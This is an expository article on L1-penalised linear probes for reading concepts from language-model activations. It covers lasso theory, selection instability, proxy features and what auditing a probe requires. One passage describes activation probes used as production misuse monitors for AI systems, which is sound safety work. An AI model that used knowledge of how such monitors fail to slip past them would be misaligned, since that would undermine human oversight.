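# L1-penalised linear probes as a sparse, auditable baseline for reading concepts from model activations

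## What is an L1-penalised linear probe, and how does it choose its coefficients?

An L1-penalised linear probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a concept is present in a text, such as "this text is in French" or "this user wants help with a cyberattack". It takes a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model computes internally while processing the text. The L1 penalty is a term in the probe's training that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of places inside the model, each with a weight. A person can review this list in a few minutes, whereas an ordinary probe has thousands of weights, too many to review. Statisticians have used the penalty for thirty years to get readable models from data with many variables, and it appeals to people who study language models for the same reason. However, a short list that predicts well can still be a poor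 account of how the model represents the concept.

### Activations, neurons and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token or text, and each entry in that vector is a coordinate. BERT-base, an older, much-studied model, has 768 coordinates at each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in all.

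Most layers of a transformer read from and add to a shared running vector called the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe it as the communication channel between layers. Inside each layer, a feed-forward block (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and adds a compressed result back to the stream. Strictly, a neuron is one coordinate of that longer vector just after the nonlinearity, but the term is also used loosely. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), for example, uses it for any of the 9,216 coordinates in the BERT activations it searches for signs of machine-written text.

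A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from a frozen model's activations. Researchers run the model over labelled texts without changing its weights, store the activations, and fit the classifier to them. If a label belongs to a whole passage, they need one vector per passage, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest taking the average or maximum of each coordinate over the passage's tokens. A dense probe uses every coordinate and usually has an L2 penalty, which applies to the squares of the probe's weights. An L1 probe has a penalty on their absolute values instead, and the coordinates with nonzero weights after fitting form its selected set.

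Reading concepts from activations can make it cheaper to monitor a model for misuse. A company can have a second language model check every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is comparably capable. The activations already exist once the model has processed the text, so only the probe adds to the cost. This work at Google DeepMind informed misuse probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, but the team also found that probes trained on short inputs do badly on long ones. More recently, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that their probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks of agent transcripts, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text, at a setting that flags at most 5% of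 benign transcripts. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor (2026) describes linear probes as starting to reach production while more advanced ways of looking inside models remain experimental. Developers design these monitors for accuracy, which can make them harder to interpret. Alfano and colleagues' probe is a recurrent network with about 350,000 trainable parameters, and nobody could check its decisions by reading them.

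Models seem to represent more concepts than they have coordinates, a kind of compression that researchers call superposition, so one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions, together called a dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and any given latent is active on few inputs. An L1 probe can take latents as input instead of coordinates, and the mathematics is the same.

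### The training objective

For one text with coordinates x₁, x₂ and so on, the probe's estimated probability p that the concept is present comes from a weighted sum on the log-odds scale:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The w's are the weights and b is the intercept, which sets the prediction when every coordinate is zero. Given n labelled texts, with yᵢ = 1 if text i shows the concept and 0 if it does not, training finds the weights and intercept that minimise

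(1/n) Σᵢ ( −yᵢ log pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ) + λ ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … )

The sum over texts is the logistic loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The rest is the L1 penalty. The number λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of weight adds to the penalty. At λ = 0, the probe fits the training labels as closely as it can. At a large enough λ, every weight is zero, so the probe predicts the same probability for every text. Replacing the penalty with (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …) gives the L2 version.

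Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the L1 penalty for linear regression and named the method the Lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Picking the best subset of predictors gives a readable model, but small changes in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, is more stable but keeps every predictor. Tibshirani wanted a method as readable as subset selection and as stable as ridge regression, though the Lasso is less stable when predictors correlate. The paper also extends the penalty to logistic regression, the form that probes use, and demonstrates it on 83 medical cases.

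Which penalty predicts better depends on how the relevant information is spread across the predictors. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, only one of eight predictors mattered, and the Lasso's median squared error was 0.89, against 3.53 for ridge regression. In another, all eight had the same modest effect, and ridge regression's error was 2.30, against 4.87 for the best-tuned Lasso. This suggests that an L1 probe should do well if a few coordinates carry most of a concept, and worse than a dense probe if the concept is spread thinly over many. The accuracy gap between the two on the same activations is therefore worth reporting, as a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by using only a few coordinates.

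Most probing code sets λ indirectly. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the user guide to the regression tools in a widely used Python library, writes the penalty with a setting C in the denominator. With n equally weighted texts, λ = 1/(nC), so a smaller C means a stronger penalty and fewer nonzero coefficients. The BERT study on machine-written text used C = 0.005, which would make λ 0.2 on 1,000 texts and 0.02 on 10,000. Readers therefore need both C and the size of the training set to know how strong the penalty was. Doubling the data while keeping C fixed halves λ.

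The penalty also depends on each coordinate's scale. If a coordinate is multiplied by ten, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight to get the same effect, and incurs a tenth of the penalty. Tibshirani therefore assumes that every predictor has mean zero and variance one. Activations need the same standardisation, because their coordinates can differ widely in scale and the selection would otherwise favour the larger ones.

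### Why most weights are exactly zero

Consider a coordinate j whose weight is currently zero. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to that weight is

gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

which is the average, over all texts, of the probe's error multiplied by the coordinate's value. It is large when the coordinate rises and falls with the mistakes that the probe still makes. Now move the weight a tiny distance ε away from zero, in whichever direction helps. The loss drops by about |gⱼ|ε and the penalty grows by exactly λε. If |gⱼ| is smaller than λ, the move costs more than it gains and the weight stays at zero. If |gⱼ| is larger than λ, the weight grows, the gradient shrinks as the errors shrink, and the weight settles where the gradient's size equals λ. So at the solution every selected coordinate has |gⱼ| = λ, and every coordinate outside the selected set has |gⱼ| no larger than λ.

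The same step raises an L2 penalty by (λ/2)ε². For a tiny ε this is far smaller than |gⱼ|ε, so any nonzero gradient moves the weight off zero. This is why a dense probe has thousands of small weights and almost no zeros.

The gradient in this condition depends on the errors left by the rest of the probe. A coordinate can carry a good deal of information about the concept and still get a zero weight because coordinates already in the probe have removed the errors it would have corrected, so a zero weight is not evidence that the coordinate is unrelated to the concept.

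Tibshirani also illustrates the case of two weights. He expresses the penalty as a limit t on the sum of the absolute weights, where each t corresponds to some λ. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the permitted region is a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. Points of equal loss form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the penalised solution is where the smallest ellipse to reach the square touches it, which is often at a corner. The region for an L2 penalty is a disc, which has no corners, so the ellipse almost never touches it exactly on an axis.

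When features are uncorrelated and standardised, and the loss is the squared error of ordinary regression, the solution has a closed form. Each penalised weight depends only on its own unpenalised weight z:

w = sign(z) · max( |z| − λ, 0 )

This is called soft-thresholding. It moves every weight towards zero by λ and stops any weight that reaches zero. Suppose three uncorrelated features A, B and C have unpenalised weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and λ is 0.3. Then A gets 0.6, B gets 0.1 and C gets 0. With this loss, the gradient is the penalised weight minus the unpenalised one, so the optimality condition is easy to check. The gradient is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for A and 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 for B, both equal to λ in size. For C it is −0.1, which is smaller than λ in size, so the weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty with the same λ would divide each weight by 1.3, giving roughly 0.69, 0.31 and 0.08,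 so all three features would stay.

Repeating the calculation for other values of λ traces a path of solutions:

| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | A, B |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | A, B, C |

Features enter in order of their strength as λ falls, and each then gains weight at a steady rate. Software computes the weights in much the same way. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) describes an algorithm that starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero and lowers it to a thousandth of that value, typically in 100 steps evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each step, the algorithm starts from the previous solution and cycles through the features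 until the weights stop changing. For each feature, it calculates the weight given all the others, then applies soft-thresholding.

The logistic loss is not quadratic, so a logistic probe's weights follow curves rather than straight lines as λ falls, and the subtraction in the example is only a guide to how they change. Friedman and colleagues fit a quadratic approximation to the loss around the current weights, solve that problem by soft-thresholding, and repeat. The condition for a weight to stay at zero still holds exactly for the logistic loss.

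That condition also determines which coordinate enters a logistic probe first. With all weights at zero and no penalty on the intercept, the probe predicts the overall share of positive texts, π, for every text. The gradient for coordinate j then has size π(1 − π) times the difference between its averages on positive and negative texts. So, on standardised coordinates, the first to enter is the one whose average differs most between the two classes. Gurnee and colleagues list this difference in means as a way of ranking neurons, alongside the size of L1 coefficients. The two rankings agree on the top coordinate but can differ after it, because later entries on the L1 path depend on the probe's current predictions, while the difference in means is computed separately for each coordinate.

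Paths on real data are less orderly than those in the table. Tibshirani notes that a weight does not always shrink steadily as the penalty grows. With three or more predictors and at least moderate correlation between them, a Lasso weight can even have the opposite sign from the unpenalised one, so a positive weight does not reliably mean that the concept increases with the coordinate. The number of training examples also limits how many weights can be non-zero. Friedman and colleagues fit a leukaemia dataset with 72 observations of 3,571 genes, where the L1 penalty selects at most 72 genes however small λ becomes, while ridge regression gives all 3,571 a non-zero weight. Similarly, a probe trained on 500 texts with 9,216 coordinates can select at most 500 coordinates, even if the concept is visible in all of them.

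### Shrinkage, and why people refit

The surviving weights in the example are too small. Soft-thresholding subtracted 0.3 from each, which was a third of A's weight and three quarters of B's. A's weight was a little over twice B's before the penalty and is six times B's after it. Statisticians call this distortion shrinkage bias. It exaggerates the gap between strong and middling coordinates, which matters if the weights are read as a measure of importance.

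Lowering λ reduces the bias but lets in more features. At λ = 0.05 the weights of A and B are nearly right, but C is also selected. λ controls both the number of features selected and the size of their weights, and a value that suits prediction tends to select too many features. In his first simulation, Tibshirani generated datasets of 20 observations with eight mildly correlated predictors, three of which really mattered. He tuned the penalty by a form of cross-validation, which estimates error on unseen data. The Lasso selected exactly the right three predictors in only 2.5% of runs, but its selection included all three in 95.5%. Exhaustive search for the best subset selected exactly the right three in 24% of runs, but included all three in only 53.5%. Twenty observations is a tiny sample, and these numbers would not carry over to a probe with thousands of texts. Still, the pattern is a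 reason to expect that an L1 list tuned for accuracy will include the relevant coordinates along with some others.

The usual remedy is to fit two probes. The first uses an L1 penalty to select coordinates, and the second, with an L2 penalty or none, learns new weights for those coordinates alone. In the example, refitting A and B with a light L2 penalty of 0.05 gives weights of about 0.86 and 0.38, which restores the original ratio. Gurnee and colleagues retrain a logistic probe on the selected neurons regardless of how the neurons were selected. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same two-step method, training L2 probes on neurons selected with the Lasso.

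*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* describes its protocol as L1 selection and L2 evaluation, but its L2 probe uses all 9,216 coordinates, not just the ones L1 selected. The study keeps this dense probe fixed so that later experiments on the selected coordinates all use the same classifier. The probe's accuracy is evidence about BERT's activations as a whole and does not show how well the selected coordinates perform alone.

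Refitting corrects the weights but doesn't change which coordinates were selected. If a coordinate was selected because of a coincidence in the training texts, refitting on the same texts will reproduce that coincidence and may give the coordinate a larger weight. Using new texts for the second fit, or at least for testing it, prevents the coincidence from making the probe look more accurate than it is.

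### What an auditable baseline requires

A baseline is the simple method that a more elaborate one has to beat. It is auditable if someone other than its maker can check it, which first requires a list of coordinates short enough to go through item by item. There is no fixed cutoff, but ten coordinates are plainly manageable, and at several hundred the advantage over a dense probe has mostly gone.

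An auditor also needs to be able to explain single decisions. The probe's log-odds for any text are exactly the intercept plus one contribution per selected coordinate, which is the weight times the activation. Suppose a logistic probe has refitted weights of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B and an intercept of zero. If A is two standard deviations above its average on some text and B is one below, A contributes +1.8 and B contributes −0.4, so the log-odds are 1.4 and the probability is about 0.80. The auditor can see that the decision was mainly due to A and that B counted slightly against it. With the shrunken weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the contributions would be +1.2 and −0.1, and B would look almost irrelevant, so refitting changes the explanation as well as the prediction. If the probe uses an average over tokens, each contribution can be split further by token, which lets the auditor find the words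 responsible.

This arithmetic is exact and fully explains why the probe gave 0.80, but it doesn't show what the language model was doing with A and B.

An audit also needs a result that someone else can reproduce, and ordinary software settings can make this difficult. The classifier, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, uses an L2 penalty by default, so a script that omits the setting produces a dense probe without any warning. Since version 1.8 of the library, a pure L1 penalty is requested by setting l1_ratio to 1, and the older option is deprecated. Only two solvers, liblinear and saga, support L1. Liblinear, which the BERT study used, also penalises the intercept, which the library's own comparison of solvers marks as "bad". If the concept is rare, the intercept needs to be far from zero, and penalising it can distort the other weights. Random numbers inside the solver can also lead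 to slightly different results on the same data, and the reference page recommends a stricter stopping tolerance if that happens. These differences hardly matter for predictions, but they can change the selected set, since a weight near the threshold may be zero in one run and nonzero in the next.

A second person therefore needs the texts and labels, the layer and token positions, the scaling, the value of λ (or both C and n), and the solver with its tolerance and random seed. With these, they can rerun the fit and get the same list. Getting the same list from a new sample of texts is a separate, harder test.

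### Four claims about a selected set

Papers that present a short list of coordinates often move from "these predict the concept" to "this is where the model keeps the concept" within a paragraph. Four claims of increasing strength are involved, and each requires evidence beyond what supports the weaker ones.

1. The probe detects the concept. The evidence is accuracy on texts that played no part in training, and its worth depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the case of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may only have learned to recognise people, and if every example is a person's name, it may have learned to recognise anything political.

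2. The selection is reproducible. Another sample of texts, or another reasonable setting, leads to much the same coordinates. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* builds in a check of this kind: it fits the L1 probe separately in 15 experimental cells and keeps only coordinates that the fit selects in at least 80% of them, which means 12 or more. A probe can detect a concept superbly and fail this test, because different sets of coordinates may predict equally well.

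3. The concept is located in the selected units. This localisation claim means that the model represents the concept in these particular units rather than in many interchangeable ones. Reproducibility does not establish it, since a procedure can return the same ten coordinates every time while thousands of others hold the same information. A comparison with units that nobody selected is the least it needs.

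4. The model uses the selected units. Here the claim is about cause: change those units and the model's behaviour with respect to the concept changes too. No probe can show this by itself, because fitting a probe only observes activations and never alters them.

The grammaticality study shows how much the comparison in the third claim can matter. Its probes worked well on as little as 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, selected by the Lasso. L2 probes trained on random sets of neurons of the same size, over 30 draws, also performed well above what one would expect if the grammaticality signal were confined to a few neurons. The selected neurons did better than the random ones, by a margin that grew as the sets got smaller. The study concludes that the signal is spread across most layers and that a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share of it. The accuracy of the ten-neuron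 probe alone could not have distinguished this from a signal confined to those ten neurons.

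## Why does the selected set change or mislead when activations are correlated?

A language model computes all the coordinates of an activation from the same text, so many of them are correlated. This causes two problems for an L1 probe. First, when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, which one gets the weight depends on chance, and a new sample of texts can produce a different list. Second, the probe can select a proxy, a coordinate that correlates with the relevant ones but adds nothing once they are known. It can select the same proxy on every sample, so even a perfectly reproducible list can mislead about where the concept is located. More data eventually fixes the first problem but not the second.

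### Near-duplicates and arbitrary choice

Suppose two coordinates are identical on every text, and the probe needs a total weight of 0.8 on them. Its predictions depend only on the total. Any split in which neither weight is negative adds the same 0.8λ to the L1 penalty, whether one coordinate gets all 0.8 or each gets 0.4. The training problem therefore has infinitely many solutions, and the one returned depends on how the solver works. A solver that updates one weight at a time will usually put all the weight on the coordinate it updates first and leave the other at zero. An L2 penalty favours an equal split, because the squared weights add up to 0.32 when the two coordinates share the weight equally and 0.64 when one takes all of it.

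Exact duplicates are probably rare in activations, but near-duplicates cause much the same problem. Suppose two standardised features, P and Q, have a correlation of 0.98, the target is also standardised, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The gradient for each feature's weight then equals, in size, the feature's covariance with the probe's remaining errors. Before any feature enters, this is its covariance with the target, say 0.506 for P and 0.500 for Q. As λ falls, P enters at 0.506. P's weight also reduces Q's covariance with the remaining errors, which keeps Q's weight at zero until λ reaches about 0.21. At λ = 0.3, the Lasso gives P a weight of 0.21 and Q a weight of zero, while an L2 penalty of the same size gives them 0.23 and 0.21.

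So a gap of 0.006 between two covariances keeps Q off the list for more than half of the path. With n texts, the sampling error of that gap is roughly √(2(1 − 0.98)/n), or about 0.006 for 1,000 texts. A second sample of 1,000 could easily reverse the order and put Q on the list instead of P. With 100,000 texts, the sampling error is a tenth as large. If P is the better predictor, a large enough sample will show it, and if the two are equally good, the Lasso will select both over most of the path.

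Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, review a long line of work in which correlation makes the Lasso's selection less reproducible. They also separate two aims that a method might have: to keep every member of a correlated group, or to keep only some of them because the rest are redundant. The plain Lasso isn't reliable for either. It tends to drop members of the group, and the ones it keeps can change from sample to sample. (The elastic net, which adds an L2 term to the L1 penalty, leans towards keeping the group.)

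### Four genes that rarely came back together

A medical dataset illustrates how unstable a short list can be. In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026) analysed expression measurements of 70 genes in 144 breast-cancer patients, 48 of whom died or developed metastases. They applied a Lasso penalty to Cox regression, a standard model for the time until an event, and it selected four genes: QSCN6L1, ZNF533, IGFBP5.1 and PRC1.

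They then generated 500 artificial datasets, keeping the patients' real gene measurements but drawing new event times from a model refitted on the four selected genes. They repeated the selection on each dataset with the same λ. The exact set of four genes returned in only three datasets (0.6%). The average Jaccard similarity with the original list (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) was 0.335, roughly equivalent to two or three of the original genes appearing in a list of six. Individual genes returned more often, with PRC1 selected in 78.4% of the datasets and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%. When the procedure also chose λ for each dataset, the exact set never returned and the average list grew from about six genes to nine.

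In these artificial datasets, only the four selected genes affected the outcome, yet the Lasso almost never returned exactly those four.

Several of the newly selected genes were strongly correlated with the genes they joined or replaced. IGFBP5 has a correlation of 0.978 with IGFBP5.1, while NUSAP1 and CENPA have correlations of 0.830 and 0.818 with PRC1. Schemet and colleagues offer proxy swapping as a plausible explanation for some of the changes but did not test it by removing the near-copies. With only 48 events, noise would also change which genes are selected. A probe usually has thousands of labelled texts, so these percentages are little guide to what to expect from one. Swapping can still occur whenever features are strongly correlated and the sample is too small to separate them.

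When the inputs to a Lasso have a spatial layout, odd selections can be easy to see. Manna (2026), in *Structured Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Receptive Fields in Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells*, used a Lasso to find which of 169 image pixels predict the firing of a retinal cell. At one fixed penalty it kept 27 pixels, which formed a compact block plus several isolated pixels near the edge of the image with no clear biological meaning. The isolated pixels look suspicious because of their position. The coordinates of a language model's activations have no comparable layout, so a reader can't tell from their positions which selections are arbitrary.

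### When the Lasso selects a proxy on every sample

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, asked when the Lasso finds the right features given as much data as one likes. In their setting, the target is a weighted sum of some features plus noise, and all other features have a true weight of exactly zero. Call the features in the sum relevant. The answer turns on what they named the irrepresentable condition. Take an irrelevant feature and regress it on the relevant ones. Multiply each coefficient by +1 or −1, according to the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, and add up the results. The size of the total must be less than 1, and this must hold for every irrelevant feature. In symbols, for a set S of relevant features and each feature j outside it:

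| C_jS (C_SS)⁻¹ s | < 1

C_SS is the covariance matrix of the relevant features, C_jS is the row of covariances between feature j and those features, and s is the list of signs.

If the total stays below 1 by some fixed margin, the probability that a suitable λ selects the right set of features with the right signs approaches 1 as the dataset grows. If the condition fails, that probability does not approach 1, even if we pick the best λ for each dataset in hindsight. Zhao and Yu prove both results for a fixed number of features, but only the first when the number of features grows with the data.

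For example, suppose three features each have variance 1. The first two, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated, and the target is x₁ + x₂. The third, x₃, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but has zero weight in the target. Regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6. Both true weights are positive, so the coefficients add up to 1.2 and the condition fails.

The loss is again half the mean squared error. The covariance with the target is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.2 for x₃, so x₃ enters first, at λ = 1.2. While it is alone, its weight is 1.2 − λ. x₁ and x₂ each then have a covariance with the remaining error of 1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ), or 0.28 + 0.6λ, which is smaller than λ until λ falls to 0.7, where they enter together. Below λ = 0.7, setting all three gradients equal to λ in size gives weights of 1 − 1.43λ for x₁ and x₂ and 0.71λ for x₃.

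| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | x₃ |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | x₃ |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |

No positive λ returns x₁ and x₂ alone. If one did, soft-thresholding would give each of them a weight of 1 − λ, leaving an error of λ(x₁ + x₂). The covariance of x₃ with that error is 1.2λ, which is larger than λ, so x₃ would have to enter the selected set. Reducing λ shrinks this covariance and the threshold in the same proportion, so the covariance always exceeds the threshold by 20%. Zhao and Yu explain that the penalty shrinks the relevant weights too much, and a proxy correlated with the relevant features makes up for part of the shrinkage. Using x₃ also adds less to the penalty. One unit of weight on x₃ contributes as much of x₁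 and x₂ to the prediction as 0.6 units on each, which would add 1.2 units to the penalty instead of 1.

Collecting more texts does not solve the problem, because the calculation already uses exact correlations, as if the number of texts were infinite. In a finite, noisy sample, chance can cancel the advantage of x₃ at some small λ, so that the probe selects only the true pair. Zhao and Yu's theorem implies that no sample size makes this outcome reliable.

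They simulated nearly the same case with 1,000 observations and a total of 4/3. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the proxy entered the model first and stayed in it. When they changed the 2 to −2 but kept the same features, the two coefficients cancelled and a proper choice of λ removed the proxy. In the worked case, a target of x₁ − x₂ would likewise bring the total to zero. The same correlations among coordinates can therefore be harmless for one concept and misleading for another, so nobody can certify a layer as safe for L1 selection regardless of the concept.

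### How demanding the condition is

The condition is guaranteed to hold if correlations are small enough, but they must be very small for this guarantee to apply when many features are relevant. With q relevant features, it is sufficient for every pairwise correlation to be below 1/(2q − 1) by some margin. This bound is 0.33 for two relevant features, 0.053 for ten and 0.010 for fifty. Zhao and Yu show that the bound is tight, because the condition can fail when correlations exceed it.

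The condition holds when only one feature is relevant, unless another feature is a perfect copy of it. So if one coordinate carried a whole concept, the Lasso would find it given enough data. The condition also holds for any number of relevant features if the features lie in a sequence and their correlations decay geometrically with distance along it, so it depends on how the correlations are arranged as well as how large they are.

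Zhao and Yu drew random covariance matrices and counted how many satisfied the condition. With 8 features, one of them relevant, all did. With 64 features and 8 relevant, 68.6% did, and with 256 features and 32 relevant, 19.5% did. With 64 relevant out of 256, none did. They also ran the Lasso on 100 random designs with 32 features, 5 of them relevant. The right set appeared somewhere on the path in nearly every run when the total was below about 0.8, and in hardly any when it was above about 1.3. A probe on thousands of coordinates with dozens of relevant ones is in the range where the condition usually failed in these simulations. However, activations are not random matrices, and nobody can evaluate the condition for a real concept without already knowing which coordinates are relevant.

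### False discoveries without correlation

Removing the correlations would not stop the Lasso from selecting irrelevant features. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, of which 200 have a true weight of 4, and noise of standard deviation 1. The signal is so strong that ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares weights almost always puts all 200 at the top. But as the L1 penalty was lowered, the first irrelevant feature entered the Lasso model after only about 32 relevant ones, on average over 100 runs. By the time all 200 had entered, about 15% of the selected features were irrelevant.

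Shrinkage is again the cause. At a λ that keeps the list short, each relevant feature has too small a weight or none, and the uncaptured effects of the 200 relevant features add up to something that behaves like noise. A few of the 800 irrelevant features will correlate with it by chance and can be selected. A penalty on the number of features does not shrink the weights, so it avoids this particular problem, but searching all subsets is infeasible for more than a modest number of features.

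The theorem behind the simulation assumes linear regression with independent Gaussian features, a number of observations that grows in proportion to the number of features, and a fixed fraction of relevant features. Under those assumptions, for any given share of the relevant features found, there is a minimum share of false ones in the list. No choice of λ gets below it (leaving aside values close to zero), however strong the effects are and even if there is no noise. This doesn't contradict Zhao and Yu, whose simplest guarantee holds the number of features fixed while the data grow without limit. Other positive results let the number of features grow but require the fraction that is relevant to shrink towards zero.

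A BERT probe with 9,216 coordinates and a few thousand texts looks closer to the setting Su and colleagues studied than to one with unlimited data. The minimum share of false entries rises as the fraction of relevant features rises and as the observations per feature fall. False entries should therefore appear long before all the relevant coordinates have been selected if a concept is spread over a sizeable share of them. They are less of a concern if the concept depends on ten coordinates, though Su and colleagues found their theory accurate with as few as 18 relevant features out of 1,000.

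### Sparsity against stability

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that a learning algorithm cannot be both sparse and uniformly stable. An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes its loss on any possible input by no more than a small bound, which should shrink as the number of training examples, n, grows. For ridge regression the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the Lasso has no useful bound of this kind. Because this definition concerns loss, the result does not directly show that the list of features an L1 probe selects is unstable.

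When features are duplicated, removing one training example can change which ones the Lasso selects. Suppose each feature has a copy that matches it in every training example but one. In that example, the originals and the target are zero, but the copies are not. The Lasso can put all its weight on the originals and predict that example perfectly. Without that example, putting all the weight on the copies is an equally good solution, but its prediction for the removed example can be badly wrong.

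This is a worst case, with exact copies and an unlucky resolution of the tie. The theorem is about predictions rather than selected sets, and it does not imply that the selected set changes much on ordinary data. It does rule out a blanket guarantee for sparse methods like the one ridge regression has. Something like the odd example can also happen in practice. Two coordinates can agree on every training text but differ on a new kind of text, and then it matters a good deal which one the probe selected.

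### From regression to logistic probes

These results are for linear regression, and some transfer to logistic probes better than others. The tie between identical features transfers exactly, because the logistic loss also depends only on their total weight.

The three-feature example also applies to logistic probes, at least for Gaussian features. Suppose the probability of the concept depends only on x₁ + x₂. The difference between a feature's averages on positive and negative texts is then proportional to its covariance with x₁ + x₂, so the difference for x₃ is 1.2 times the difference for x₁. The first feature to enter a logistic probe is the one with the largest difference, which here is the proxy, x₃. Near its minimum, the logistic loss behaves like a squared loss that weights text i in proportion to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the texts that the probe is least sure about count most. The irrepresentable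 condition then uses covariances with these weights, which generally changes the total, but in the Gaussian case x₃ still has a coefficient of 0.6 on each relevant feature and the total remains 1.2.

Su and colleagues proved their trade-off for linear regression specifically, so its exact curve should not be applied to a logistic probe. The shrinkage that causes the trade-off occurs in both models.

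This theory assumes that the target is a weighted sum of a few features. Labels such as "this text is in French" come from people or from another model, and the best possible linear probe for them may use every coordinate. If every coordinate helps a little, there is no short list of relevant ones to recover. Su and colleagues chose independent features partly because, with many correlated ones, it is unclear which selections should count as false. For probes, the theorems are therefore best read as warnings that L1 selection could fail to find a true short list even if one existed.

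### Good predictions from the wrong set

An L1 probe can still predict well when it selects the wrong features. The probe minimises the sum of loss and penalty, so its training loss can exceed that of the true weights by at most λ times the sum of the true weights' absolute values, whatever the correlations. In the three-feature case that sum is 2, so at λ = 0.1 the excess is at most 0.2. The actual excess is about 0.01, or 1% of the loss from always predicting the average, so the predictions are nearly perfect even though the selected set wrongly includes x₃.

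A similar argument works on new texts from the same source, as long as λ is large enough to outweigh sampling noise. The λ needed falls roughly as 1/√n, so prediction error can go to zero as the data grow without anything like the irrepresentable condition. Strong correlation can still slow the improvement, and for some designs no λ beats the 1/√n rate, but this is a much milder problem than never finding the right set.

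A proxy can even be the best choice for a probe with very few features. If only one feature is allowed, x₃ explains 72% of the target's variance after refitting, while x₁ or x₂ explains 50%. If the features are Gaussian and the concept is present whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive, a probe on x₃ alone classifies 82% of texts correctly, against 75% for x₁ alone. Someone who tested coordinates one at a time would conclude that the concept is in x₃. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that it detects the concept, but only on texts where the correlations hold. On a new kind of text where x₃ is no longer correlated with x₁ and x₂, the probe would do no better than guessing.

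A λ tuned for accuracy tends to let in irrelevant features, as Tibshirani's small simulation suggested. Schemet and colleagues also ran simulations with known true predictors, and across 32 settings cross-validation led to the exact set in only 2.1% of runs. The selected set almost never missed a relevant predictor, but on average it contained 5.9 irrelevant predictors and 3.7 relevant ones. With 50 uncorrelated candidates, increasing the sample from 75 to 600 observations raised the average number of irrelevant predictors from 6.4 to 11.1. In the settings with correlated predictors, the correlations decayed geometrically with distance, and Zhao and Yu prove that the irrepresentable condition holds for this pattern. So, at least in ordinary regression, a λ that selects the correct set would exist in large samples, but the λ that predicts best is usually smaller.

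### How serious is a swapped proxy?

Counting every substitution as a failure may be too strict. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) argues that selecting an irrelevant feature may be less of a problem if it correlates highly with a relevant one. It proposes comparing the subspaces that the selected features span (all the weighted sums of those features) instead of comparing the features one by one. In the worked case, x₁ and x₂ explain 72% of the variance of x₃, so selecting x₃ is surely a smaller mistake than selecting a coordinate unrelated to either.

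Sechidis and colleagues argue in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* that the usual measures of a selection's stability systematically underestimate it when features are redundant. Suppose ten coordinates are interchangeable and the probe selects one of them at random for each sample of texts. The selections from two samples will match only one time in ten, although they carry the same information. Stability selection, which refits the probe on random subsamples and keeps the features selected often, has the same problem. Each coordinate is selected in only about a tenth of the refits, so none looks reliable.

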